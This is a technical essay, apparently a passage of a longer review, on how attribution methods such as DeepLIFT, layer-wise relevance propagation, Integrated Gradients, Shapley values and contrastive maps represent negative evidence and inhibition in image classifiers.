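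Integrated Gradients needs a backward pass for each of many points along the line. DeepLIFT, which Shrikumar and colleagues published in 2017, needs only one. It first runs the baseline through the network and records the input z̄ that each unit receives. On the way back it replaces the slope of each ReLU with

(ReLU(z) − ReLU(z̄)) / (z − z̄),

where z is the unit's input for the actual image. This is DeepLIFT's Rescale rule. In the example, the ReLU's input falls from 1 at the baseline to −1, and its output falls from 1 to 0, so the slope is 0.5. Multiplying this by the two negative weights and the input of 2 gives 1 again.

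Deng and colleagues prove that Rescale is equivalent to applying Integrated Gradients to one layer at a time. Ancona and colleagues found that the two methods usually gave very similar results and that Rescale needed much less computation. They found an exception in recurrent networks that multiply activations together, where the amounts Rescale assigns can fail to add up to the change in the output. The attention layers of vision transformers also multiply activations, so the same caution presumably applies to them.

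### When a setting determines the amount of negative evidence

Layer-wise relevance propagation, which Bach and colleagues introduced in 2015, also passes the class score, called "relevance", back layer by layer. Its ε rule gives each input of a neuron the share z_i / Σ_j z_j of the neuron's relevance R, where z_i is the input's signed contribution. A small number ε in the denominator prevents division by zero. For the contributions (6, −3, 2) and R = 5, the rule returns (6, −3, 2). Ancona and colleagues prove that the resulting map equals gradient × input in ReLU networks.

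The αβ rule divides relevance among supporting and opposing inputs separately:

R_i = (α · z_i⁺ / Σ_j z_j⁺ − β · z_i⁻ / Σ_j z_j⁻) · R, with α − β = 1.

Here z_i⁺ is the contribution if it is positive and zero otherwise, and z_i⁻ is the contribution if it is negative and zero otherwise. The condition α − β = 1 keeps the total equal to R. Choosing α = 1 and β = 0 gives the z⁺ rule. In *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation*, Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2016) favour α = 2 and β = 1. They say these values produce sharp maps and let contradicting evidence appear as negative relevance.

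| Rule | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | Positive total | Negative total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε rule | 6 | −3 | 2 | 8 | −3 |
| α = 1, β = 0 | 3.75 | 0 | 1.25 | 5 | 0 |
| α = 1.5, β = 0.5 | 5.625 | −2.5 | 1.875 | 7.5 | −2.5 |
| α = 2, β = 1 | 7.5 | −5 | 2.5 | 10 | −5 |

With α = 2 and β = 1, the positive relevance at a neuron is twice the negative relevance, whatever the contributions were. If x₂ contributed −0.1 instead of −3, the score would be 7.9 and the rule would give x₂ a relevance of −7.9, although removing it would raise the score by just 0.1. So α and β determine how much negative relevance there is at each neuron, though the network still determines which inputs receive it. Over many layers, positive and negative relevance reach the same pixels and partly cancel, so the finished map does not keep the 2 to 1 ratio, but the amount of blue in it still depends partly on the choice of α and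 β.

The αβ rule has a worse problem when the class score is negative. Nam and Lee (2022), in *Gradient Hedging for Intensively Exploring Salient Interpretation beyond Neuron Activation*, point out that reversing the sign of the logit reverses every sign in the map and leaves the magnitudes unchanged. For example, contributions of (3, −6, −2) sum to −5. With α = 2 and β = 1, the only input that supports the class receives −10, and the two that oppose it receive 3.75 and 1.25. The ε rule returns the correct signs because it divides the negative score by the negative sum of the contributions. Anyone using the αβ rule to explain why a network rejected a class should therefore check the sign of the logit first.

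In *Layer-wise Relevance Propagation for Neural Networks with Local Renormalization Layers*, Binder, Montavon and colleagues (2016) tested whether including inhibition improves a map. They ran a deletion test, replacing pixels with random colours and measuring the area under the class-score curve, where a smaller area is better. On 5,000 images each from ImageNet and MIT Places, a collection of scenes, the area was 48.7 to 50.8 points smaller with β = 1 than with β = 0. The ε rule beat both settings on each dataset, at all three values of ε tested.

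Since the test starts with the most relevant pixels, it mainly measures whether the map ranks the right pixels highest. The results suggest that accounting for inhibition helps to identify the positive pixels, but they don't show that the negative pixels are correct. They also count against fixing the ratio in advance, because the best rule kept each contribution's own size.

Doctors might reasonably prefer maps that leave out negative contributions. Böhle, Eitel and colleagues (2019), in *Layer-wise relevance propagation for explaining deep neural network decisions*, trained a network to distinguish brain scans of Alzheimer's patients from those of healthy people. It classified 88 per cent of the test scans correctly. They made maps with β = 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, and preferred β = 0, the positive-only setting. Alzheimer's can damage small areas surrounded by tissue that looks healthy,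 and healthy tissue counts against the diagnosis. With a higher β, the healthy tissue reduces the relevance of the damage beside it, so a small damaged structure may fade from the map.

Böhle and colleagues also compared the relevance of the hippocampus, which shrinks in Alzheimer's disease, with its volume in correctly classified patients. A smaller hippocampus should have more relevance, so the two should correlate negatively. The correlation was −0.560 at β = 0, −0.562 at β = 0.25 and −0.525 at β = 0.5, but −0.361 at β = 1. They took this as a sign that maps with a low β are more biologically meaningful.

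The finding is a good reason to use β = 0 when looking for damaged tissue. It is weaker evidence about what the network did, because a map can match the known anatomy of a disease without matching the network's calculation. The relevance score also sums all relevance within the hippocampus, so positive and negative values may have cancelled at higher β. A doctor who wants to know why the network missed a patient would need to see the tissue that counted against the diagnosis, which a map with β = 0 leaves out.

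### Inhibition that succeeds completely

Keeping the signs doesn't guarantee that a map shows inhibition. Take the earlier example of the unit

h = ReLU(x₁ − x₂),

with a baseline of zero for both inputs. At (3, 2), gradient × input marks x₂ as inhibitory. At (1, 2), x₂ is strong enough to turn the unit off. The output is 0, whereas without x₂ it would be 1.

The gradient at (1, 2) is zero for both inputs, so gradient × input is zero as well. Integrated Gradients also gives zero, although it solved this problem for the saturated unit. At a fraction t of the way from the baseline to the input, the unit receives t − 2t = −t, which is negative everywhere after the start, so the gradient is zero along the whole line. Rescale divides a change in output of 0 by a change in input of −1 and also gets zero. Layer-wise relevance propagation has no relevance to distribute, whatever the values of α and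 β, because the unit's output is zero.

Shapley values do show the inhibition. They come from game theory, where they divide the earnings of a group among its members. The value of input i is its average effect over all combinations of the other inputs:

φ_i = (1/n) Σ_S [f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S)] / C(n − 1, |S|).

S runs over every set of inputs that leaves out i, and f(S) is the output when the inputs in S have their actual values and the rest have their baseline values. C(n − 1, |S|) is the number of such sets of the same size as S, so each size counts equally. At (1, 2), adding x₁ to the baseline raises the output by 1, but adding it when x₂ is present changes nothing, so its average effect is +0.5. Adding x₂ to the baseline changes nothing, but adding it when x₁ is present lowers the output by 1, so its average effect is −0.5.

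The number of sets doubles with every additional input, and a photograph has tens of thousands of pixels. Deng and colleagues therefore recommend exact Shapley values only for data with few inputs. DeepLIFT's second rule, RevealCancel, avoids most of the cost by treating each unit's inputs as just two groups. Let Δz⁺ be the total of the positive changes in the unit's input relative to the baseline, and Δz⁻ the total of the negative ones. The positive group's effect is

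Δy⁺ = ½ [ReLU(z̄ + Δz⁺) − ReLU(z̄)] + ½ [ReLU(z̄ + Δz⁺ + Δz⁻) − ReLU(z̄ + Δz⁻)],

and the formula for Δy⁻ swaps the two groups. These are the Shapley values of a game with two players. RevealCancel then divides each group's effect among its members in proportion to their contributions. For the unit at (1, 2), Δz⁺ is 1 and Δz⁻ is −2, which gives Δy⁺ = ½·1 + ½·0 = 0.5 and Δy⁻ = ½·0 + ½·(−1) = −0.5.

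| Method | At (3, 2), output 1 | At (1, 2), output 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (1, −1) | (0, 0) |
| Gradient × input | (3, −2) | (0, 0) |
| Integrated Gradients | (3, −2) | (0, 0) |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale | (3, −2) | (0, 0) |
| αβ rule, α = 2, β = 1 | (2, −1) | (0, 0) |
| DeepLIFT, RevealCancel | (2, −1) | (0.5, −0.5) |
| Shapley values | (2, −1) | (0.5, −0.5) |
| Removing one input at a time | (1, −2) | (0, −1) |

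A signed map can show inhibition that partly suppresses a unit but not inhibition that silences it completely. A unit that is off because something suppressed it looks the same as a unit that received no input. Checking completeness does not reveal the difference, because the output has not changed from the baseline and the attributions, all zero, correctly sum to zero. Cui and Fan propose judging maps by the gap between the attributions and the output they should account for, but the silenced unit's empty map would pass that test too.

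The problem is less severe in networks with biases. With a bias of 1, the unit is ReLU(1 + x₁ − x₂), which is active at the baseline. It is off at (1, 3) but on for the first half of the line from the baseline to that point, so Integrated Gradients gives (0.5, −1.5). Methods that follow such a line can therefore detect suppression if the unit is active somewhere on it, while the plain gradient, taken only at the input, cannot.

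Deng and colleagues' general formula for passing relevance down divides RevealCancel's two effects, Δy⁺ and Δy⁻, by the total change Δy. This total is zero for a silenced unit with a zero baseline, so software has to use the two effects directly. RevealCancel also cannot distinguish between members of the same group. They share the group's effect in proportion to their contributions, even if only one of them was needed to turn the unit off.

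### Dark pixels and the choice of baseline

Experiments support the objection from Smilkov and colleagues that multiplying by the pixel value hides black objects. Brocki and Chung (2020), in *Input Bias in Rectified Gradients and Modified Saliency Maps*, put black squares on half of 4,000 photographs and trained a small network to detect them. It reached 99.8 per cent accuracy on the test images, and the square was the only cue it could have used. They then made maps with Rectified Gradients, which drops weak signals during backpropagation and multiplies the result by the input, and every pixel inside the squares scored exactly zero.

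The same bias appeared with ordinary objects. In a model of faces, the maps for "eyeglasses" highlighted the area around a pair of sunglasses instead of the dark lenses. Rescaling the pixels from 0–255 to −0.5–0.5 only shifted the bias from dark pixels to medium grey ones, so grey owls faded from the maps.

Brocki and Chung recommend leaving out the multiplication. This makes black squares visible, but it brings back the problem of the dark ball on a bright background. Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT multiply by the difference from the baseline instead, so with a single-colour baseline they always give zero to pixels of that colour. A white or grey baseline would let them mark a black square, but objects of the baseline's colour would disappear.

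Deng and colleagues also regard a black baseline as biased, because a white pixel differs from it by 255 and a nearly black one by almost nothing. They recommend averaging the map over many baselines that differ slightly and randomly from the image, so that the map isn't biased towards any colour. This corrects the colour bias well but weakens the main argument for signed maps. The attributions add up to the average difference between the image's score and the baselines' scores. If the baselines closely resemble the image, this difference will usually be small, and the map no longer accounts for the whole score.

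Cui and Fan defend the black baseline on the grounds that people and models both understand images through pixel values, for which zero is the natural starting point. They also observe that DETR, an object-detection network, still produces boxes and class scores for a completely black image. They argue that an explanation should treat those outputs as the baseline output and account only for the change from them. This is sound advice for any baseline, and it follows from the formula for Integrated Gradients. Their argument for black itself is weaker, because many pipelines subtract an average colour, after which zero no longer means black.

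The baseline can also change which inhibition a map shows. For the silenced unit at (1, 2), a baseline of (1, 0) keeps x₁ and removes only x₂. Integrated Gradients and Rescale then both give (0, −1), the full effect of the suppression. But to choose this baseline, someone must already suspect x₂. A signed map describes the difference between an image and its baseline, so its blue areas mean little to a reader who doesn't know the baseline.

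### Carrying positive and negative evidence separately

Another objection is that positive and negative contributions can cancel inside the network, as well as across colour channels or within a region. Suppose a pixel with the value 2 feeds two hidden units whose output weights are 2 and −2. The pixel contributes +4 through one unit and −4 through the other, so a signed map gives it zero.

Ying, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Convolutional Neural Networks from Excitations*, avoid this by calculating two maps. Their method, PANE (positive and negative excitation), divides the weights of each layer into two groups. P contains the weights whose contributions have the same sign as the unit's total, and N contains those whose contributions have the opposite sign. For two layers, with layer 2 closer to the output, the method combines them as

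positive map = P₂P₁ + N₂N₁,
negative map = P₂N₁ + N₂P₁.

An input that inhibits an inhibitor therefore counts as positive. For the pixel with two hidden units, the positive map contains 2 and the negative map contains −2, as long as other inputs make the total score positive.

Ying and colleagues tested PANE on 1,000 pictures of cats and dogs and 1,000 ImageNet pictures. They removed up to 1 per cent of the pixels, starting with those the map marked most strongly, and measured the average drop in the predicted probability. The positive map alone generally came second to guided backpropagation. When they removed the least important pixels instead, guided backpropagation did very badly and the positive map did well. They also added the positive and negative maps together. The table compares this sum with the best result of any method in the first test, after removing 1 per cent of the pixels.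 A larger drop is better.

| Dataset and network | Best result in the first test | Positive plus negative map |
|---|---|---|
| Cats and dogs, AlexNet | 0.127 | 0.447 |
| Cats and dogs, VGG-16 | 0.101 | 0.074 |
| ImageNet, AlexNet | 0.496 | 0.756 |
| ImageNet, VGG-16 | 0.541 | 0.421 |

Including the negative map improved results greatly on AlexNet but worsened them on VGG-16. There is reason to be careful with the gains, because adding the two maps gives (P₂ + N₂)(P₁ + N₁), where each bracket is the layer's full set of weights. In a ReLU network, the sum is therefore the ordinary gradient, except at inputs that are exactly zero. Ying and colleagues present their method as independent of gradients and did not compare it with the plain gradient. Their AlexNet result probably shows how well the plain gradient does on this test.

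The test may also favour noisy maps. Nam and Lee report that networks are more vulnerable to changes scattered across an image than to changes in one connected area. If a gradient map marks isolated pixels all over the image, changing those pixels could therefore cause a large drop in probability even if they aren't the evidence the network normally uses.

Ying and colleagues found that the positive and negative maps were nearly mirror images, with large positive values at the same pixels as large negative ones. For a picture of a dog and a cat, Nam and Lee passed the relevance for "dog" back through the positive weights alone and then through the negative weights alone, and the two results looked much the same. They attribute this to strongly active neurons, which receive most of the relevance either way. If that is right, each map by itself mostly shows where the network is active, and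 only the difference between them shows whether the evidence is for or against the class.

PANE also does not solve the problem of inactive units. It replaces each ReLU with the ratio of its output to its input, which is zero when the unit is inactive, so nothing passes through that unit in either map.

Nam and Lee start with a late-layer map like Grad-CAM's but keep its negative values. They scale the positive and negative parts to the same total and propagate each separately back towards the pixels. A location counts as evidence for the class only if its positive part outweighs its negative part, and the user can adjust how much positive evidence the map retains. Irrelevant objects and background receive negative scores.

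They report better results than earlier methods on PASCAL VOC 2007, MS COCO 2014 and ImageNet, as measured by the pointing game, an insertion test, the ratio of relevance outside and inside the object's outline, and mean average precision. Maps do better on most of these measures when their positive values fall on the labelled object. The results support using negative evidence to sharpen the positive part, much as Binder and colleagues' results do, but a map could do well on these measures even if its negative pixels had no effect on the classifier's score.

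## The case for measuring evidence against rival classes

A classifier picks the class with the highest logit, so a feature can raise the logit for "zebra" and still make "zebra" less likely. A mane, for example, might add 2 to the zebra logit and 3 to the horse logit. A map of the zebra logit would show the mane as positive evidence, but someone asking why the network nearly chose "horse" would want to see it counted against "zebra". Some researchers therefore define positive and negative evidence relative to the other classes. They explain the output after softmax instead of the logit, or subtract the rival classes' maps from the target's.

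### From logits to log-probabilities

For a target class t, the logarithm of the softmax probability p_t is

log p_t = s_t − log Σ_j exp(s_j).

The gradient of the last term is Σ_j p_j·∇s_j, the mean of all the logit gradients weighted by the classes' probabilities. This gives

∇log p_t = ∇s_t − Σ_j p_j·∇s_j.

Suppose a pixel has a gradient of +2 for the target, which has a probability of 0.6, and +3 for the only rival, which has 0.4. The probability-weighted mean of the gradients is 0.6·2 + 0.4·3 = 2.4, so the gradient of the target's log-probability is 2 − 2.4 = −0.4. The pixel is positive on the logit map and negative on the log-probability map. If its value rises by 0.1, the target's logit rises by 0.2 and the rival's by 0.3, so the target's probability falls from 60 to about 57.6 per cent. If the gradients are −1 and −3 instead, the pixel is negative on the logit map and positive on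 the log-probability map, where its gradient is +0.8.

Collecting the target's own terms makes the comparison clearer:

∇log p_t = (1 − p_t)·(∇s_t − Σ_{j≠t} α_j·∇s_j), with α_j = p_j / (1 − p_t).

The bracket compares the target with an average of its rivals, weighted toward the likely ones. In the first example it is 2 − 3 = −1, and multiplying by 0.4 gives −0.4 again.

Supporters of signed maps value attributions that add up to the output being explained. Explaining the log-probability loses this property, since even in a ReLU network without biases, gradient × input for log p_t does not add up to log p_t. Comparing class t with a single rival r keeps it, because log(p_t / p_r) = s_t − s_r, and the products add up to the log odds between the two classes.

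### Adding the same amount to every logit

A logit map can also change while the classifier's decisions stay the same. In *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) add the same function of the image, g(x), to every logit. This changes each logit's gradient by ∇g. The probabilities stay the same for every image because the addition multiplies every exp(s_j) by exp(g(x)), which cancels in the softmax.

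If g has a gradient of −3 at the example pixel, the two logit gradients become −1 and 0. The logit map now marks the pixel as inhibitory, while the log-probability gradient is still −1 + 0.6 = −0.4. Since g can be any function, it can make the logit map look like almost anything without changing any prediction. Srinivas and Fleuret conclude that individual logits and their gradients are meaningless on their own.

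That conclusion goes a little too far, because a logit map still correctly describes what moves the logit, and ordinary training does not add an arbitrary g. But a logit can contain a part shared by all classes, which does not affect the prediction, and a map of one logit cannot separate this part from the rest.

Srinivas and Fleuret also ask why logit gradients look sensible if they could be arbitrary. They suggest that a logit behaves like a measure of how typical the image is of its class. To test this, they trained an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, with an extra loss term that pushed this implicit measure towards the real distribution of images. The gradients became more structured and more explanatory, although accuracy fell from 78.01 to 72.20 per cent. Pushing the measure away from the real distribution made the gradients less structured and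 less explanatory. If they are right, a logit map of a zebra marks what makes the picture look like a typical zebra, which may differ from what makes the network prefer "zebra" to "horse".

Using softmax outputs instead of logits removes the shift problem but doesn't guarantee a stable map. The same paper shows that two networks can have similar losses but very different loss gradients. The loss here is −log p_t, so log-probability maps can also differ greatly between such networks.

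### Subtracting a map of the other classes

Gu, Yang and Tresp (2018), in *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation*, began by finding that layer-wise relevance propagation produced almost identical maps for different classes in the same image. They tested it on pretrained AlexNet, VGG16 and GoogLeNet, mostly with the z⁺ rule. For each image, they made maps for the three most probable classes and for ten classes drawn at random from the top hundred. In a picture with a zebra and an elephant, the map for either class highlighted both animals.

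They blame the ReLU units and the pooling layers, which pass on only the largest value in each small region. The image alone determines which units are active and which values pass, so relevance reaches much the same pixels for every class. Their remedy, contrastive layer-wise relevance propagation, makes a second map for a "non-zebra" and subtracts it:

R_contrast = max(0, R − R_dual).

They build the non-zebra in two ways. The first spreads the zebra's score evenly over the other classes and propagates it back from there. The second starts from the zebra's output but reverses the sign of its last-layer weights.

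Suppose the stripes, the grass and the elephant's trunk receive relevance of (4, 2, 1) in the zebra map and (1, 2, 4) in the non-zebra map. Subtracting the second map from the first gives (3, 0, −3), and the final clamp changes this to (3, 0, 0). The method therefore uses the rival classes to find the target's pixels but hides the pixels that favour those rivals. When both maps distribute the same total relevance, their difference sums to zero, so the negative evidence the clamp discards equals the positive evidence it keeps. Subtraction also can't recover inhibition that has reduced a unit's output to zero, because that unit passes no relevance back for any class.

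Gu and colleagues tested the method on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. They first ran a pointing game, keeping varying amounts of each map. Both versions of the method located the object better than ordinary relevance propagation on AlexNet and VGG16, but guided backpropagation did better at some settings on VGG16. In a second test, they replaced a 9 × 9 patch around each map's highest point with average colours and measured how much the target's score fell.

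| Map used to choose the patch | AlexNet | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|
| Random position | 0.077 | 0.081 |
| Gradient | 0.172 | 0.376 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.184 | 0.448 |
| Relevance propagation | 0.162 | 0.371 |
| Contrastive, other classes | 0.209 | 0.384 |
| Contrastive, reversed weights | 0.203 | 0.391 |

Contrast helped on both networks, but on VGG16 the gain was small and guided backpropagation still performed much better. The test is also a poor match for the method because it measures only the fall in the target class's score, so a patch that supports zebra and horse equally would do well on it.

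### Weighting rivals by their probability

Spreading the score evenly treats a golf ball as being as serious a rival to the zebra as a horse. In 2022, Yipei Wang and Xiaoqian Wang proposed weighted contrast, which subtracts each rival's map in proportion to its softmax probability:

φ_weighted = φ_t − Σ_{j≠t} α_j·φ_j.

Here φ_j is the map for class j, and the α_j are the same weights as in the log-probability formula. For the plain gradient, weighted contrast therefore equals the log-probability gradient divided by 1 − p_t. They showed that for most gradient-based methods, weighted contrast gives the same pattern as starting the backward pass at the target's probability instead of its logit.

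Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025), in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, repeated the main experiments with their own code. On nine pretrained ImageNet networks, they nudged every pixel in the direction of the sign of its map value. Following the logit map raised the logit, while following the weighted map raised the probability and the accuracy. Subtracting only the strongest rival's map also worked, but subtracting the mean over all rivals gave nearly the same results as the logit map. To match the published results, they had to correct an equation and triple the stated perturbation limit. The original authors confirmed that they had used the larger limit.

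The second experiment is closer to how people use maps. Eriksson and colleagues fine-tuned VGG-16 to recognise 200 species of birds and selected images where the second most likely species had a probability above 0.1. They made Grad-CAM maps without the final ReLU and blurred everything except the positive or the negative regions, changing the same number of pixels for both kinds of map. The table shows each species' average share of the top two species' combined probability.

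| Regions kept | Top species, logit map | Top species, weighted map | Second species, logit map | Second species, weighted map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole picture | 0.712 | 0.712 | 0.288 | 0.288 |
| Positive only | 0.747 | 0.858 | 0.461 | 0.759 |
| Negative only | 0.428 | 0.271 | 0.402 | 0.199 |

The last row is the most important for interpreting negative values. Keeping only the regions that the logit map marked as evidence against the second species raised that species' share from 0.288 to 0.402. Blurring most of a bird probably moves any two species closer to equal odds, so this increase doesn't prove that the regions supported the second species. But keeping only the corresponding regions from the weighted map lowered the share to 0.199 despite this effect. Replacing the blur with black or with average colours gave the same pattern.

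The review also disputes Wang and Wang's report that non-contrastive maps have much larger positive areas than negative ones. In every picture Eriksson and colleagues showed, Grad-CAM without its ReLU had much larger negative areas. They suspect the discrepancy comes from how the two teams drew the maps, and that possibility is a reason not to infer much from how much of a map is shown as negative.

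Extensions of the method worked less well. A version of Srinivas and Fleuret's full-gradient map was entirely negative and needed rescaling before it showed any contrast. On a vision transformer, contrastive Grad-CAM mostly produced nonsense. A method that follows attention weights through the layers did better, and separated rice from noodles in an image containing both.

### Competition at each pixel

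Subtraction removes whatever the target shares with its rivals, even when the shared feature matters. A network may use fur to narrow a picture down to "cougar" or "lynx", but a map of cougar minus lynx would leave the fur out. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Walter, Vreeken and Fischer (2025) try to keep such features while still making classes compete. They argue that much of the unspecific colouring in attribution maps comes from explaining logits.

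Their method first makes a map H_c for every class c in a chosen set K. At each pixel it then applies a softmax across the classes' map values:

M_c = exp(H_c / 0.1) / Σ_{k∈K} exp(H_k / 0.1).

Finally, it multiplies H_c by M_c and sets the result to zero unless M_c exceeds 1/|K|, the value for an even split, by more than 0.01. Suppose a pixel has the value 0.5 for both cougar and lynx and 0 for two unrelated classes. M is then about 0.50 for each cat, well above the threshold of 0.26, so the pixel stays in both cats' maps with a value of about 0.25. Subtracting one cat's map from the other's would have removed the pixel.

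The rule is less suited to showing evidence against a class, because it uses competition to choose which pixels to show but takes their signs from the original map. If a pixel has the value 0.2 for the target and 0.3 for its only rival, M for the target is 0.27 and the pixel is set to zero, although it favours the rival. If the values are −0.1 and −0.5, the pixel favours the target but keeps its minus sign.

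The paper's first version, from March 2025, was titled *Now you see me! A framework for obtaining class-relevant saliency maps*. It tested the rule on 12,500 grids, each made of four ImageNet photographs, and measured the share of positive attribution that fell in the correct quarter. It also ran an insertion test on single pictures, starting from a blurred image. Higher values are better in both tests, and each table cell shows the score before and after the rule is applied. Guided Grad-CAM is the product of guided backpropagation and Grad-CAM, and ViT is a vision transformer.

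| Map | ResNet-50, correct quarter | ResNet-50, insertion | ViT, correct quarter | ViT, insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.72 → 0.91 | 0.73 → 0.74 | 0.40 → 0.43 | 0.54 → 0.51 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.35 → 0.89 | 0.63 → 0.65 | 0.27 → 0.54 | 0.46 → 0.46 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.75 → 0.92 | 0.69 → 0.70 | 0.38 → 0.49 | 0.58 → 0.52 |
| Gradient × input | 0.40 → 0.56 | 0.52 → 0.53 | 0.33 → 0.45 | 0.56 → 0.51 |
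| Integrated Gradients | 0.42 → 0.58 | 0.56 → 0.57 | 0.36 → 0.50 | 0.55 → 0.55 |

The gains on the grids are large, but the test suits the method unusually well. Walter and colleagues used the four classes in the grid as the set K, so the rivals in K were exactly the classes shown in the other quarters. On MS COCO, whose photographs show several objects in natural scenes, the average gain for ResNet-50 was only 0.04.

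The insertion scores barely rose on ResNet-50 and mostly fell on the transformer. Walter and colleagues reply that insertion gives higher scores to maps that cover the whole object, while their maps may mark only the handle that distinguishes a coffee mug from a beer glass. *CAPE* (2024) offers some support for this, since its maps also emphasised regions that distinguish classes, and a variant that restored the shared regions scored better on common metrics. The insertion results still give little reason to think that the rule finds the pixels most important to a network's prediction.

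In one example, a network classified a picture as a zebra with near certainty. Removing the pixels that guided backpropagation marked for "bison" reduced the probability of "zebra" to zero. Removing the pixels that the new rule marked for "bison" left it at 0.97, and removing those it marked for "zebra" reduced it to 0.01.

The February 2026 revision of *Hidden in Plain Sight* reports improvements of up to a factor of two for 18 attribution methods on seven architectures. The paper's summary for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, repeats those figures.

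### Confident predictions and the choice of rivals

Softmax gradients shrink when the network is confident. The gradient of p_t is p_t·(1 − p_t) times the weighted contrast, so the factor is 0.24 at a probability of 0.6 and about 0.001 at 0.999. Rescaling a single gradient map corrects for this because every pixel has the same factor, but it can't recover the map if the computer has rounded the probability to one and the gradient to zero. SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients average gradients over several images, so the images on which the network is unsure will dominate the average. Computing the contrast from the logits avoids both problems.

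Contrast also helps less when the classifier is confident. Eriksson and colleagues repeated the blurring test on images where the second species had a probability below 0.1. The top species' average share was 0.985 for the whole picture. Keeping the positive regions gave 0.981 with the logit map and 0.979 with the weighted map, so contrast made practically no difference there. Keeping the negative regions gave 0.442 and 0.351, respectively. They think the maps of many weak rivals largely cancel each other, and found that gradients for a dominant class are around three to four times as large as those for the others. Contrast is therefore most useful for close decisions and for mistakes, where a user can compare the correct class with the one the classifier chose.

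Whether a pixel counts as evidence for or against the target also depends on which rivals the user includes. Suppose a pixel's gradients are 2 for the target, 3 for one rival and 1 for another. The pixel counts against the target when compared with the first rival and for it when compared with the second. If the three classes have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the gradient of the target's log-probability is −0.2, a single value that doesn't show that the two comparisons differ in sign.

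In *Contrastive Explanations in Neural Networks*, Prabhushankar, Kwon and colleagues (2020) ask why a network chose class P rather than a rival class Q. They feed Grad-CAM the gradient of −log p_Q instead of the gradient of P's logit. This gradient is Σ_j p_j·∇s_j − ∇s_Q, where s_j is the logit of class j and p_j is its softmax probability. When the network is almost certain of P, the gradient approaches ∇s_P − ∇s_Q, so it doesn't vanish as the network becomes more confident.

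Their map of the evidence for a spoonbill over a flamingo marked the neck, and their map for a bull mastiff over a boxer marked the snout. Most of the 999 possible rivals in ImageNet, such as a golf ball or a minibus, produced the same map, which marked the dog's face. When they set the rival class Q equal to the predicted class P, the map marked a cat beside the dog. The cat was keeping the network from full confidence in its prediction.

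Choosing the wrong rival class is therefore often harmless, but only because most comparisons are uninformative. The useful comparisons are between similar classes, where the choice of rival changes the map. *CASE* (2025) automates this choice by subtracting the gradient components that the target shares with classes the network often confuses with it. Its maps differed more between classes than those of other methods but only matched them on faithfulness.

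Dependence on the choice of rivals is not a defect as long as the map names them.

### Scoring maps on logits or on probabilities

Eriksson and colleagues object that every result in the weighted-contrast experiments relies on the class probability. They found the results unsurprising because a map computed from the probability should beat one computed from the logit on such a test. The gradient experiment is open to this criticism almost by definition, because a small step along the gradient of any output will raise that output. The blurring experiment is better evidence because it makes large changes to the image, and a gradient need not predict their effects.

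Testing on logits has the opposite bias. Srinivas and Fleuret recommend measuring the change in probability or accuracy when pixels are removed, because adding g to every logit can change a logit test's result without changing the classifier. Researchers have not settled on one practice. The deletion test in *DAVE* (2026) tracks the target's probability, whereas *Seeing Through Distractions* (2026) still explains the target's logit.

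The grid test avoids this choice of output. But *How to Probe* (2025) explains that the test counts only positive attribution. Like other localisation scores, it therefore ignores pixels with negative attribution.

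## The case for explaining inhibition with other images and tools

InceptionV1, a photograph classifier from 2014, contains units that respond to black-and-white pictures. According to Dynamically Typed, a machine learning newsletter, these units work mostly through negative weights from colour detectors, so they become less active as a picture contains more colour. An attribution map of a black-and-white photograph cannot show this inhibition, regardless of how it treats negative values, because the photograph contains no colour to mark.

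Some researchers think that maps of single images miss much of a classifier's inhibition. A signed map, or a map that contrasts classes on one image, can mark an inhibiting feature only if the image contains it, and images of a class usually lack the features that count most against that class. These researchers therefore look for inhibition in other images, such as images of other classes or images that excite and inhibit a unit at the same time.

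### What negative weights make possible

Wang, Powell and colleagues (2022), in *Why do networks have inhibitory/negative connections?*, prove that networks without negative weights can represent only a narrow range of functions. If no weight is negative and the activation function never decreases, raising an input cannot lower any unit's activation in the first layer. The same is then true of every later layer, including the output. Biases don't change this, because they add the same constant for every input.

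Such a network cannot compute "exactly one of two inputs is on". Going from (0, 0) to (1, 0) has to raise the output from 0 to 1, and going on to (1, 1) has to lower it to 0 again. A single negative weight solves the problem:

s = ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂) − 2·ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1).

Wang and colleagues give the example of a deer for which green straight leaves and red curved leaves are toxic, while green curved leaves and red straight leaves are edible. Neither colour nor shape alone is evidence for or against "edible". Similarly, in a convolutional network without negative weights, darkening a pixel could never raise a logit, so a ball being darker than its background could not raise the "ball" logit.

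However, the proof concerns one output at a time, while a classifier compares several. For example, a classifier could give "exactly one" the logit x₁ + x₂ and "none or both" the logit 2·ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) + 0.5. Neither logit uses a negative weight, yet the class with the larger logit is correct for all four inputs, because comparing two logits is equivalent to subtracting one from the other and checking the sign. The theorem therefore does not show how much inhibition trained classifiers use inside their layers.

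Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez (2024), in *Diverse visual feature selectivity is enabled through inhibitory feature surrounds*, argue that networks use a lot of inhibition. About half the weights in a typical network are negative, but the usual account of how a network builds its features includes only the positive ones. For example, a rabbit detector combines detectors for legs, ears and eyes. Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez think that each feature also has an "inhibitory surround", a set of other features that keep it from responding too widely. They tested this idea by lesioning, which means disabling a network's inhibitory connections to see what changes, and they report that the results support it.

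Their conference abstract gives no measurements, so it provides little indication of the size of the effect. Lesions are also hard to interpret. Removing all of a unit's negative weights raises its input on almost every picture, so later layers receive larger values than they were trained on. Accuracy could collapse even if the negative weights only kept the totals in range. Knowing which pictures start to activate the unit after the lesion would be more informative.

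The weights of individual units offer more direct evidence. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* examines InceptionV1 units that respond where fine detail on one side meets a smooth area on the other. Many of the weights into one such unit excite it when a pattern appears on the left and inhibit it when the same pattern appears on the right. Without the inhibition, the unit would also respond to fine detail that covers both sides.

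### Why the most inhibiting pictures can mislead

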